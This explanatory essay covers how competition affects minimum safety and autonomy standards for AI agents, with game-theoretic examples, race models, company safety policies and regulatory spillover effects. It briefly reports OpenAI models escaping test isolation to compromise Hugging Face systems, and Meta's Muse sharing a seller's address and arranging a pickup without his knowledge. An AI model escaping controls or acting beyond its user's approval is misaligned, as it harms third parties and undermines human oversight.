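# Enforcing minimum standards for deployed AI agents under competition

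## What a minimum standard for AI agents is, and why one firm's restraint can fail

A minimum standard for AI agents is a rule that sets the least safety, or the least human control, that every agent on a market must have. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software, accounts or tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For example, it might compare prices on a dozen websites, fill in an order form and pay. Governments have long set minimum standards for wages, ships, aircraft and banks, and a similar problem has arisen in each field. A supplier that meets the standard bears a cost that a supplier ignoring it avoids, so it may lose business if customers can switch. The standard may then weaken even where most suppliers would rather keep it.

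The difficulty became practical for consumer agents in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Meta announced Muse, an agent that shops, sends emails and plans trips (Bell, 2026, *Meta reveals its AI agent*). Later that month OpenAI launched agents called Dots, which browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots initially came only with a $100 plan, but on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. A start-up, Instinct, offers a similar service. The three firms are competing for the same customers with agents that can spend money and write to strangers.

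### Floors, ceilings, targets and pledges

A minimum standard, also called a floor standard, sets the least that every vendor must do and leaves each free to do more. For example, a law could require every agent to get its user's approval before paying for anything, and a vendor could choose to add a spending limit.

A ceiling sets the most that a supplier has to do, or the most that a lower level of government may require. In the United States, federal law can override state law (preemption), and a federal minimum also becomes a ceiling when it bars states from requiring more. A best-practice target describes what good suppliers achieve, for others to work toward, and a supplier that misses it breaks no rule. A voluntary pledge can be as exact as a statute, but it binds only the firm that makes it, and that firm can rewrite it, as the AI company Anthropic has done with its safety policy.

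A pledge is a case of unilateral restraint, meaning a precaution that one firm or country takes without any assurance that its rivals will take it too. Under competition, that assurance is what matters, and a floor provides it only if somebody enforces the floor. An unenforced floor leaves a careful firm in roughly the same position as a pledge would.

### Safety standards and autonomy standards

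Some minimum standards concern how dangerous a system is and what its developer has done about it, including testing before release, safeguards against misuse, and incident reporting. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, lists measures of this sort that users may never notice. OpenAI tested the agent on hacking exercises and runs a programme that rewards people for finding biological risks. An outside organisation, SecureBio, tested whether the agent could help someone cause biological harm.

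OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for public institutions that can evaluate models before release and a legal requirement that companies that develop, host and deploy models secure the systems they control. The paper draws on an incident during OpenAI's internal security tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had instructed them to target.

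An autonomy standard is a minimum standard for what an agent may do without a person's approval, or for how a person can stop it. It would typically require approval before a payment or a deletion, a log of the agent's actions, and a working way to halt it. Safety and autonomy can vary independently. For example, a thoroughly tested agent may have unrestricted access to a bank account, while a poorly tested one has to ask before every click.

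*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a decision separate from the agent's capability. To show this, the paper takes a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States and changes only the user's role, keeping the model, tools and request the same.

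| Level | Role of the user | Who plans and acts | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Control the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Edit the plan; take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Request changes or pause, perhaps without a way to take over |
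| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approve or reject; supply passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Read the activity log; use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which a given agent may operate. Limiting the agent's autonomy guarantees the user a minimum amount of control, so a law requiring certificates would still set a minimum standard. Vendors could give users more control than the certificate requires, but not less. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, has adopted the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

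Dots and Muse work at level 4 when they buy things. Dots use ChatGPT Wallet, which requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Meta has announced a similar rule for Muse in the UK, where each purchase needs separate approval even if the shopper has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

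Both products could operate at other levels of autonomy for other actions, and this difference mattered in one early mishap. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, used Muse to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup without his realising that anyone was coming, as Sood recounted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026). Meta was then still investigating whether the agent had exceeded its permissions. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) later reported Robb's explanation that a standing setting had let Muse answer messages, and that he had expected another approval before any visit. A rule about purchases would not have covered the case. An autonomy standard therefore has to specify kinds of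 action, because a single level for a whole product is too imprecise.

Whether an action deserves a check depends partly on whether people can undo it. For Operator, an earlier agent that Feng and colleagues place at level 2, OpenAI ranked actions by their potential for harm and by how easily someone could reverse the result. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists payments, emails and the deletion of calendar events among the actions that need explicit confirmation. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the need for approval as a feature of the agent's design and reversibility as a property of the action itself. If a vendor's software update removes the approval step for emails, people still cannot undo the sending of one.

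A stop button protects users less than it seems to. Ortiz noted in *Dots opens up* (2026) that OpenAI has added a view in which users can monitor, stop or redirect what their Dots are doing. But the French developer Mistral warns users of its agent, in the help page *Safety and approvals*, that the stop button comes with no guarantee and that they should treat an action as done once it has reached an outside system. For payments and messages, most of the protection therefore comes from approval beforehand.

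### Two vendors and a confirmation step

An invented example shows how competition can lead vendors to drop such a step even when they would like to keep it. Two vendors, A and B, sell shopping agents in a market with a total profit of 100. Both agents ask for confirmation before each purchase, and each vendor earns 50.

Suppose A drops the step and B does not. Customers prefer A's quicker agent, and 15 of profit moves from B to A. Without the step, A's agent makes more mistakes, so A also expects to pay 5 in liability claims. A ends with 50 + 15 − 5 = 60, and B with 35. If B then drops the step too, A loses its advantage and the market divides evenly again. Each vendor now expects to pay 5 in claims and earns 45. Outsiders, such as merchants who ship orders that nobody wanted, suffer 30 in uncompensated harm, 15 from each vendor's agents.

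| | B keeps the step | B drops the step |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the step** | A 50, B 50 | A 35, B 60 |
| **A drops the step** | A 60, B 35 | A 45, B 45 |

A earns 10 more by dropping the step, whatever B does. If B keeps the step, A earns 60 by dropping it and 50 by keeping it. If B drops the step, A earns 45 by dropping it and 35 by keeping it. B faces the same figures, so both vendors drop the step and earn 45 each, less than the 50 each they earned at the start. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The combined total for the vendors and outsiders falls from 100 to 60.

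A vendor that wants to protect outsiders faces the same problem. If B keeps the check while A drops it, B ends up 10 worse off than if it had dropped the check too, and it protects outsiders only from mistakes by the agents of the customers who stay. The customers who leave buy through an agent without the check.

Now add a law that requires the step. A regulator detects a violation with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *F*, so that a vendor which cares only about average results will treat dropping the step as costing *pF*. If B complies, A compares 60 − *pF* with 50. If B does not, A compares 45 − *pF* with 35. In both cases A keeps the step when

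*pF* > 10.

The compliance condition is that the expected penalty for breaking a rule must exceed the gain. Here the gain is 10, which is the 15 of business won minus the 5 of expected liability. When the condition holds for both vendors, each earns 50 instead of 45, so both are better off under the rule. This gives firms one honest reason to ask for regulation, though a firm hoping to burden smaller competitors might ask for it too.

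The condition is harder to meet when detection is poor. If the regulator catches one violation in two, *p* is 0.5 and the penalty must exceed 20. If it catches one in five, the penalty must exceed 50, which is a vendor's whole ordinary profit. If it catches one in twenty, the penalty must exceed 200, which is twice the profit of the entire market, and a vendor may be unable to pay it. A government in that position has to improve detection or find a sanction other than a fine, such as exclusion from its market.

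### The assumptions that produce the result

Much of the later disagreement about minimum standards is about the assumptions in this example. One assumption is that customers dislike the step. A vendor gains from dropping it only if the extra business is worth more than the added liability of 5. If customers did not care about the step, a vendor that was the only one to drop it would fall from 50 to 45, and no law would be needed.

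Approvals seem to irritate people. Users of Operator complained that it was slow and sometimes kept asking for help with tasks it should have managed alone, according to Futurism's *Double Agent*. Vendors have responded by offering ways to reduce the prompts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always allow" setting that ends repeated prompts for some actions, though riskier ones may still need confirmation. Mistral offers a similar option that lasts for a session. Steele reported that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

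None of this measures how many customers a vendor would lose by keeping the step, and there is some evidence that keeping it could attract customers. OpenAI advertises the check on every purchase as a selling point of its wallet. AARP, the American association for older people, has reminded its readers that Operator once spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and people who remember that may well be glad of the check. In late 2026 both OpenAI and Meta still required approval for purchases, as the invented vendors do at the start.

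The example also depends on the harm falling on outsiders, who have no contract with the vendor and may not know whom to sue. That keeps expected liability at 5. If it were above 15, dropping the step would lose money whatever the rival did. When the harm falls on customers instead, those who can see it will take it into account when they choose an agent. The Toronto case harmed both a customer and an outsider. Robb's address went to a stranger without his knowledge, and the buyer, who had never chosen to use Muse, waited about 20 minutes and left with nothing.

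The figure of 30 also rests on the assumption that confirmation prevents mistakes. Feng and colleagues warn that users who lose interest may approve whatever the agent puts before them. If nobody reads the confirmations, a law requiring them would still annoy customers but protect very few outsiders.

The remaining assumption is that each vendor chooses alone and cannot make its good conduct conditional on the other's. Vendors that compete year after year can do this. Suppose B keeps the step for as long as A does, and drops it for good the year after A defects. If A defects, it earns 60 once and 45 in every later year, instead of 50 every year. If *d* is the value A places today on a unit of next year's profit, keeping the step is at least as good when 50 ≥ 60(1 − *d*) + 45*d*, or when *d* is at least two thirds. An established company could easily be that patient. But B must be able to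 see the defection, and a quiet change in what counts as a "higher-risk" action is harder to spot than a missing confirmation screen. A newcomer with no market share also has little to lose from retaliation.

### Competition among firms and competition among governments

Governments can face the same incentives. Suppose A and B are in different countries, and each government decides whether to require the confirmation step by law. Investment, jobs and tax revenue now move between the countries, as well as customers. If each government cares only about its own vendor's profit, the figures are the same as before, and both governments drop the requirement. Writers on regulation call this a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their standards because others have lowered theirs or because they expect them to.

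But governments care about more than vendors' profit, and this can change the answer. Suppose the harm of 15 from each vendor's agents falls on people in that vendor's home country. A government that counts this harm in full gains 10 for its vendor by dropping the requirement but loses 15 for its residents, so it keeps the rule even if the other government does not. Firms can therefore face a dilemma when their governments do not. The governments face one too if the harm falls abroad, or if a government gives the harm less than two thirds of the weight it gives its vendor's profit.

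The remedies differ too, because a government can impose *F* on either of two vendors in its country, but two governments have no comparable authority above them. They can adopt the same minimum, known as a harmonised standard, but must then find a penalty that each will accept. Or a single government can set a market-access condition, allowing only products that meet its standard to be sold on its territory, wherever the vendor has its headquarters. Ortiz reported that Dots arrived late in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland because regulatory approvals took extra time. OpenAI accepted the delay to enter those markets, which suggests that rules at the point of sale can bind a foreign vendor, though a single late launch cannot show how burdensome a rule such a vendor would accept.

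Evidence about one kind of competition is therefore weak evidence about the other. If a vendor drops a safeguard because a rival has done so, one government may be able to make both restore it. But if governments are lowering their rules to attract vendors, no single regulator can undo that by fining firms, and a country that acts alone has to rely on how much vendors value its market.

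## The case that competition wears standards down

The two vendors and their confirmation step illustrate an argument about the whole AI industry. Precautions slow a firm down or lose it sales, customers do not pay extra to spare other people harm, and rivals do not wait. So even a precaution that every firm would like to keep will last only if a rule binds them all.

The argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) requires only that safety work speeds a developer up less than other uses of the same money would. This can be true even when safety work helps a developer move faster, for instance by exposing faults early. Some precautions are better value than any alternative, but firms adopt those in their own interest, so no standard is needed for them.

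The premise about customers holds where outsiders suffer the harm and the vendor does not pay for all of it, as with the two vendors. The premise about rivals depends on how close they are. A company two years ahead could spend six months on testing and still lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

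### Releasing early to keep a head start

Economists have built models on these premises. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci consider two identical firms, each with a new AI product that it can release now or one period later. Neither firm knows whether its product is safe. With probability λ it is unsafe, in which case releasing it causes a catastrophe, and the firm pays *L* in liability and withdraws the product. A firm with a safe product earns 1 per period if it is the only seller, and the two firms share the market if both are selling.

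A firm that waits can test its product in private. The test catches an unsafe product with probability β and never flags a safe one. But if one firm releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market, a share *k*, when the other arrives. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to the data that early users supply and to the difficulty of switching, which grows once an agent has learned a user's habits. They also allow the two products' risks to be correlated, to a degree ρ between 0 and 1, because developers build on similar models and may inherit the same flaws.

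Over a single period, an early release is worth (1 − λ) − λ*L* to a firm alone in the market. Choi and colleagues concentrate on cases where this is negative, so that releasing now makes an expected loss. Suppose first that the test is perfect. An early release then reveals nothing that the test would not, and the firms together earn most if both wait. The temptation to move first comes from the larger share later, which is worth

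δ × (probability that both products are safe) × (*k* − ½),

where δ is the weight the firm gives to the second period. If this gain exceeds the expected loss, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If it lies between half the loss and the whole loss, a firm waits when it expects its rival to wait and releases when it expects its rival to release, because two firms that release together split the loss between them. Choi and colleagues call this second outcome a race driven by "fear of missing out". If the gain is below half the loss, both firms wait.

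To illustrate the effect of correlation with invented figures, suppose a safe product earns 100 per period for a firm alone in the market. The product has a 40% chance of being unsafe, and liability is 200 if it is. Releasing now is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 in expectation. Suppose also that the first firm to release keeps 90% of the market and that both periods count equally. Each firm's expected profit over the two periods is as follows.

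| | Both products safe or both unsafe (ρ = 1) | Risks independent (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait and test | 30 each | 42 each |
| One releases early, the other waits | 34 for the early firm, 6 for the other | 36 for the early firm, 28 for the other |
| Both release early | 20 each | 32 each |

When the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, a firm does better by releasing early whether its rival waits (34 against 30) or releases early too (20 against 6), so both firms end up with 20 instead of 30. When the risks are independent, a firm does better by waiting if its rival waits (42 against 36) and by releasing early if its rival does (32 against 28). The difference arises because a head start helps only if the rival's product also proves safe and comes to market, which has a 60% chance in the first case and a 36% chance in the second. An industry whose products all rest on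 a few similar models is therefore more prone to early release.

Competition can also cause too much waiting. If the products are either both safe or both unsafe, a firm can learn whether its own product is safe from its rival's release, without releasing its own. If the early firm's later share is reduced from 90% to 60%, a firm whose rival has already released earns 24 by waiting and only 20 by releasing too, so each firm would like the other to go first. When tests are poor, so that release is the best way to learn, there may be fewer early releases than would maximise the firms' joint profit. In the general model, as the probability of danger rises, the outcome moves from a race to excessive waiting, and then to a range where firms are right not to release early.

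The model also gives a reason to doubt that liability could replace a standard. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues find that private and social incentives match when the firm's liability, *L*, equals *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm to society and *C* is the consumers' benefit for each unit of the firm's profit. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm, for example, the firm should pay a third of the harm. But two competing firms can still race at that level of liability, because each is also trying to take business from the other. Choi and colleagues doubt that governments have good tools for shrinking head starts or making products less alike, and conclude that direct rules, such as the EU's AI Act, may be warranted.

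This conclusion depends on some strong simplifications. It assumes that firms choose when to release a product but cannot spend more to make it safer, that they do not compete on price or quality, and that withdrawing an unsafe product stops the harm at once. The last assumption makes an early release look safer than it would be for an agent whose mistakes keep causing harm after it is withdrawn.

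### More firms and more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

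The result depends on the assumptions that being first is enormously valuable and that a disaster hurts every firm, whoever causes it. When enough firms compete, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI has turned negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

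What a government should do also depends on the number of firms. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer. When there are many firms, they also make AGI more dangerous, but when there are few, they can make it safer because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. A general limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms.

Yet one finding suggests that rivals may wait. If a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar possibility in a model where two firms continually choose their speed. Once capability outruns safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Mutual pausing can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by breaking it alone, but racing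 can be one too, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. A later paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), notes another result from the earlier paper, that pausing is harder to sustain when firms can hide how capable their models are.

So in theory, a voluntary slowdown could work without a law if rivals can see each other's progress and believe each other's commitments. None of these papers measures how often real developers meet these conditions.

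### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks first published in September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July, gives a reason for the policy's rewrite that closely follows the argument of this section. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the others would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The rewrite is therefore evidence of what Anthropic expected competition to do, not of business it had already lost.

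Competition was only part of the explanation. When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that its safeguards so far had come at reasonable cost, but that some of those it expected to need later might be impossible for one company. As an example, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged its own highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

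The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such models make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, full logs of critical development work and outside review, but does not guarantee that it will meet the recommendation.

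Appendix A of the policy contains commitments that fall between the two and depend on competitors. They also depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning either that it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it then promises |
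|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
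| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These conditions are hard to meet. A single secretive competitor could prevent Anthropic from having strong evidence about all its competitors, and clear evidence of a lead is scarce when developers are a few months apart. This has become a practical matter. Constantin reported that Anthropic had said, some weeks before the end of November 2026, that it now met its own threshold for AI greatly speeding up its research. It remains uncertain how close its competitors are.

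No row covers the case that worries people most, in which a rival with a highly capable model and weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then but does not promise to. If it goes ahead mainly because other developers' models already create much of the risk, it needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

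One objection is that a promise which gives way to competition was never a constraint, since Anthropic kept it while that was easy and withdrew it before it could become difficult. Anthropic has replied publicly that the old policy did change what it built. To comply, the company developed filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it had activated the stricter level of safeguards by May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and California, New York and the EU have since begun to require published frameworks. Anthropic also says it could have kept the old wording by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose.

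The reply shows that a voluntary promise can have effects well beyond the company that makes it. But all of its examples come from the period when companies could comply without much difficulty, and the objection is about what happens once compliance becomes difficult. Anthropic largely agrees with its critics on that point, and now says that having third parties govern all the relevant developers is probably the best way to put its recommendations into effect.

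The other two developers had reserved some freedom earlier. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to them. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said, less specifically, that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. OpenAI thus started from a requirement it could loosen if a rival behaved badly, while Anthropic now starts from its own plans and promises more when rivals behave well. OpenAI's version is easier for outsiders to check, because they can see whether it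 has announced an adjustment.

### Amodei's argument for a common limit

By the summer of 2026, people inside AI companies were asking governments to step in. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with an accelerator and no brake, as Quartz (2026) reported. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

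Amodei took up the phrase in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable would greatly reduce the danger. The only measure he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Common safety standards and limits on speed required companies to coordinate, and he expected some forms of coordination to need government support. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

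Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November and set out principles for a federal law. He still opposed a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also opposed relying on liability alone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with him about liability because the incentives are misaligned, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standard badly inadequate.

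On the same day, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moving more than 100 further technical staff to safety and security work. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Appendix A does not appear to have required any of these steps, which is some evidence that a company will accept delay without a guarantee from its rivals.

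Anthropic will wait alone for only about a fifth as long as it would accept under a common rule, though. Amodei suggested that the law should forbid developers to use a much more capable new model to improve its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will wait 14 days. In a passage that Reece quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), Amodei calls the company's wait "much shorter" than the one he proposes for everyone. The difference may reflect competition, but Amodei also describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that may grow longer, so caution about an untried measure could explain part of it.

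In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated that the 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the 14 days by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. The model behind these figures is uncertain, but even two months is far short of the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher about the voluntary wait, writing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that its inadequacy nearly left him speechless.

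Lifland's larger disagreement is about who the rule must cover. He thinks safety requires slowing down for many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so a law binding only American companies would leave the same problem between countries.

### Why the firms do not simply agree

American antitrust law makes it hard for developers to agree on a slower pace, even if every one of them would gain from it. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to release products later restricts supply, as a cartel would. Good motives may not make such a pact legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price and argued that such competition would make buildings unsafe. The court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement on how to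 test a model would probably be easier to defend than one on when to release it.

In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company would not wait for one. The allegation does not prove that any agreement existed, but it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even talk of one. Developers avoid this legal risk if each slows down by its own decision or if they all obey the same statute. But developers that lobby for such a statute are suspected of protecting themselves from newcomers.

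The companies would also have to agree on what to limit. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI surpasses people in intelligence. Reece observed that Amodei was more concerned with how fast AI advances. An antitrust waiver would make a pact lawful, but a member could still break it in secret, and a company that never joined could carry on as before.

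## The case that competition can leave standards alone or raise them

A race to the bottom happens only if rivals gain by offering less protection. Some scholars doubt that governments usually gain this way. Others describe markets in which a strict rule spreads because firms find it cheaper to follow one rule than several. Some AI developers say that a careful company can pressure its rivals to match it.

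### States as sellers of location

The US has federal minimum environmental standards partly because of a fear that states would otherwise let factories pollute in order to attract them. The law professor Richard Revesz challenged this reasoning in 1992. In his view, a state sells a factory the right to operate there in exchange for paying its taxes and following its rules. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) asks why competition should be harmful in this market when it is beneficial in the market for ordinary products.

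He relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which capital moves freely between states and workers stay where they are. New capital raises wages, and a state can attract it by allowing more pollution, which harms residents. Competition drives each state to tax capital just enough to pay for the public services that capital uses. Each state then allows more pollution only until the extra wages equal the value residents place on the lost environmental quality. Oates and Schwab show that this is also the best result for all the states together.

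The result changes if states tax or subsidise capital on net. Suppose, with invented figures, that a looser limit would raise wages by 8 and cause 10 in harm. A state with no net tax refuses it. A state that also collects 3 in net tax from the new capital gains 11 and accepts, so its standard ends up too lax. A state that instead pays newcomers a subsidy of 3 rejects even a change that raises wages by 12 and causes 10 in harm, because it gains only 9 after the subsidy, and its standard ends up too strict. Revesz considers the evidence mixed on whether American states tax or subsidise capital overall, and concludes that imperfect competition could justify federal ceilings as easily as federal floors.

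He also argues that a minimum standard may only shift competition to other policies. If federal law forces a state with lax pollution rules to tighten them, the state may relax its workplace safety rules to keep its factories. Similarly, governments that agreed on an approval rule for AI agents could still compete for vendors through weaker liability law or lower taxes.

Saleska and Engel (1998), in *Facts Are Stubborn Things*, object that the Oates and Schwab result assumes ideal competition, and that Revesz gave no reason to prefer it to the prisoner's dilemma. Engel had surveyed people who set or influence state environmental standards. Nearly a third of the regulators said their state had altered a standard when another state's was less strict, and somewhat fewer said the same of when another's was stricter. Studies of where firms locate find that environmental rules have little effect.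 Saleska and Engel infer that some states give up environmental quality and get almost nothing in return.

In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997), Revesz answered that sellers in healthy markets also adjust their prices in response to one another, that the relaxed standards may have been too strict before, and that even a small effect on where firms locate could make relaxing standards worthwhile for a state. These answers weaken the survey as proof of a race to the bottom, but they are not evidence for his own model. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, have since examined 35 years of state enforcement and found the lopsided responses between states that a race to the bottom would produce.

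The Oates and Schwab model assumes that pollution stays in the state that allows it, and Revesz makes an exception to his argument for harm across borders, which he accepts is a compelling reason for federal rules. This exception matters a great deal for AI agents, because an agent can place a mistaken order with a foreign merchant as easily as with a local one. But Revesz warns that a badly aimed rule can make such harm worse. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on pollution in the local air, which a state could meet by having its factories build taller chimneys and send the smoke to its neighbours. The United States had two chimneys over 500 feet tall in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. A country that judged its agents only by complaints from its own residents might create a similar incentive to shift harm abroad.

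### The California effect

In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described how trade can raise standards. He called this the California effect, because California's large market and strict rules have at times set the standard for other American states. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, explain how it works. A country bars imports that fail its product standard, so foreign manufacturers redesign their goods to keep selling there. These exporters may then lobby for a stricter rule at home, because they would rather make one product than two and because the rule would raise costs for domestic competitors that have not redesigned theirs.

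German carmakers went through these steps in the 1980s. They already built cars that met strict American emission limits. When worry about acid rain grew in Germany, the government pressed the European Community to tighten its own limits, and it supported the change more strongly because German carmakers were ready for it. The new limits gave those carmakers an advantage over some of their European rivals, at least for a while.

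Perkins and Neumayer found a similar pattern among developing countries. Those that exported cars and parts to countries with stricter emission limits tended to have stricter limits themselves. Perkins and Neumayer chose cars because the effect should be especially strong for them, so the finding may not carry over to other goods. In *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) looked at all spending on pollution control by American states from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California.

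The effect works best for standards that describe the product, because a customs officer can test a car but cannot see whether the factory polluted a river. For an AI agent, asking for approval before making a payment is a feature of the product. Protecting the model from theft is part of how the developer works, which is much harder for a foreign regulator to check.

The lobbying step also looks weaker for agents. German carmakers gained from a stricter rule because some of their rivals lacked the technology to meet it. Any vendor can add a confirmation screen, so a firm that already has one would gain little from a rule requiring it, beyond stopping rivals from winning customers by leaving it out.

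### Bradford's conditions and an agent in the cloud

The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended Vogel's idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She argues that firms often apply EU rules to their business worldwide, even when no other government has adopted them. Some firms then ask their own governments to adopt the rules, as Vogel described. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) gives five conditions under which a single jurisdiction can set rules that firms follow worldwide.

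Strict rules in one market can raise standards elsewhere only if foreign firms are unwilling to lose that market. EU rules on recycling old cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, but had almost no effect on American ones, which sold very few cars in Europe. The large agent vendors want European customers, and OpenAI was willing to launch Dots late there. A small vendor with few customers in Europe might stay out of the market.

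The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish violations. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, were unsure whether the EU would have enough for AI. In 2021, Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon 746 million euros under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But that same year, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. The European Commission expected its proposed AI Act to require only 1 to 25 extra staff in each member state. An office of that size could buy an agent and test whether it asks the user before making a payment, but it would struggle to check a developer's account of months of safety testing.

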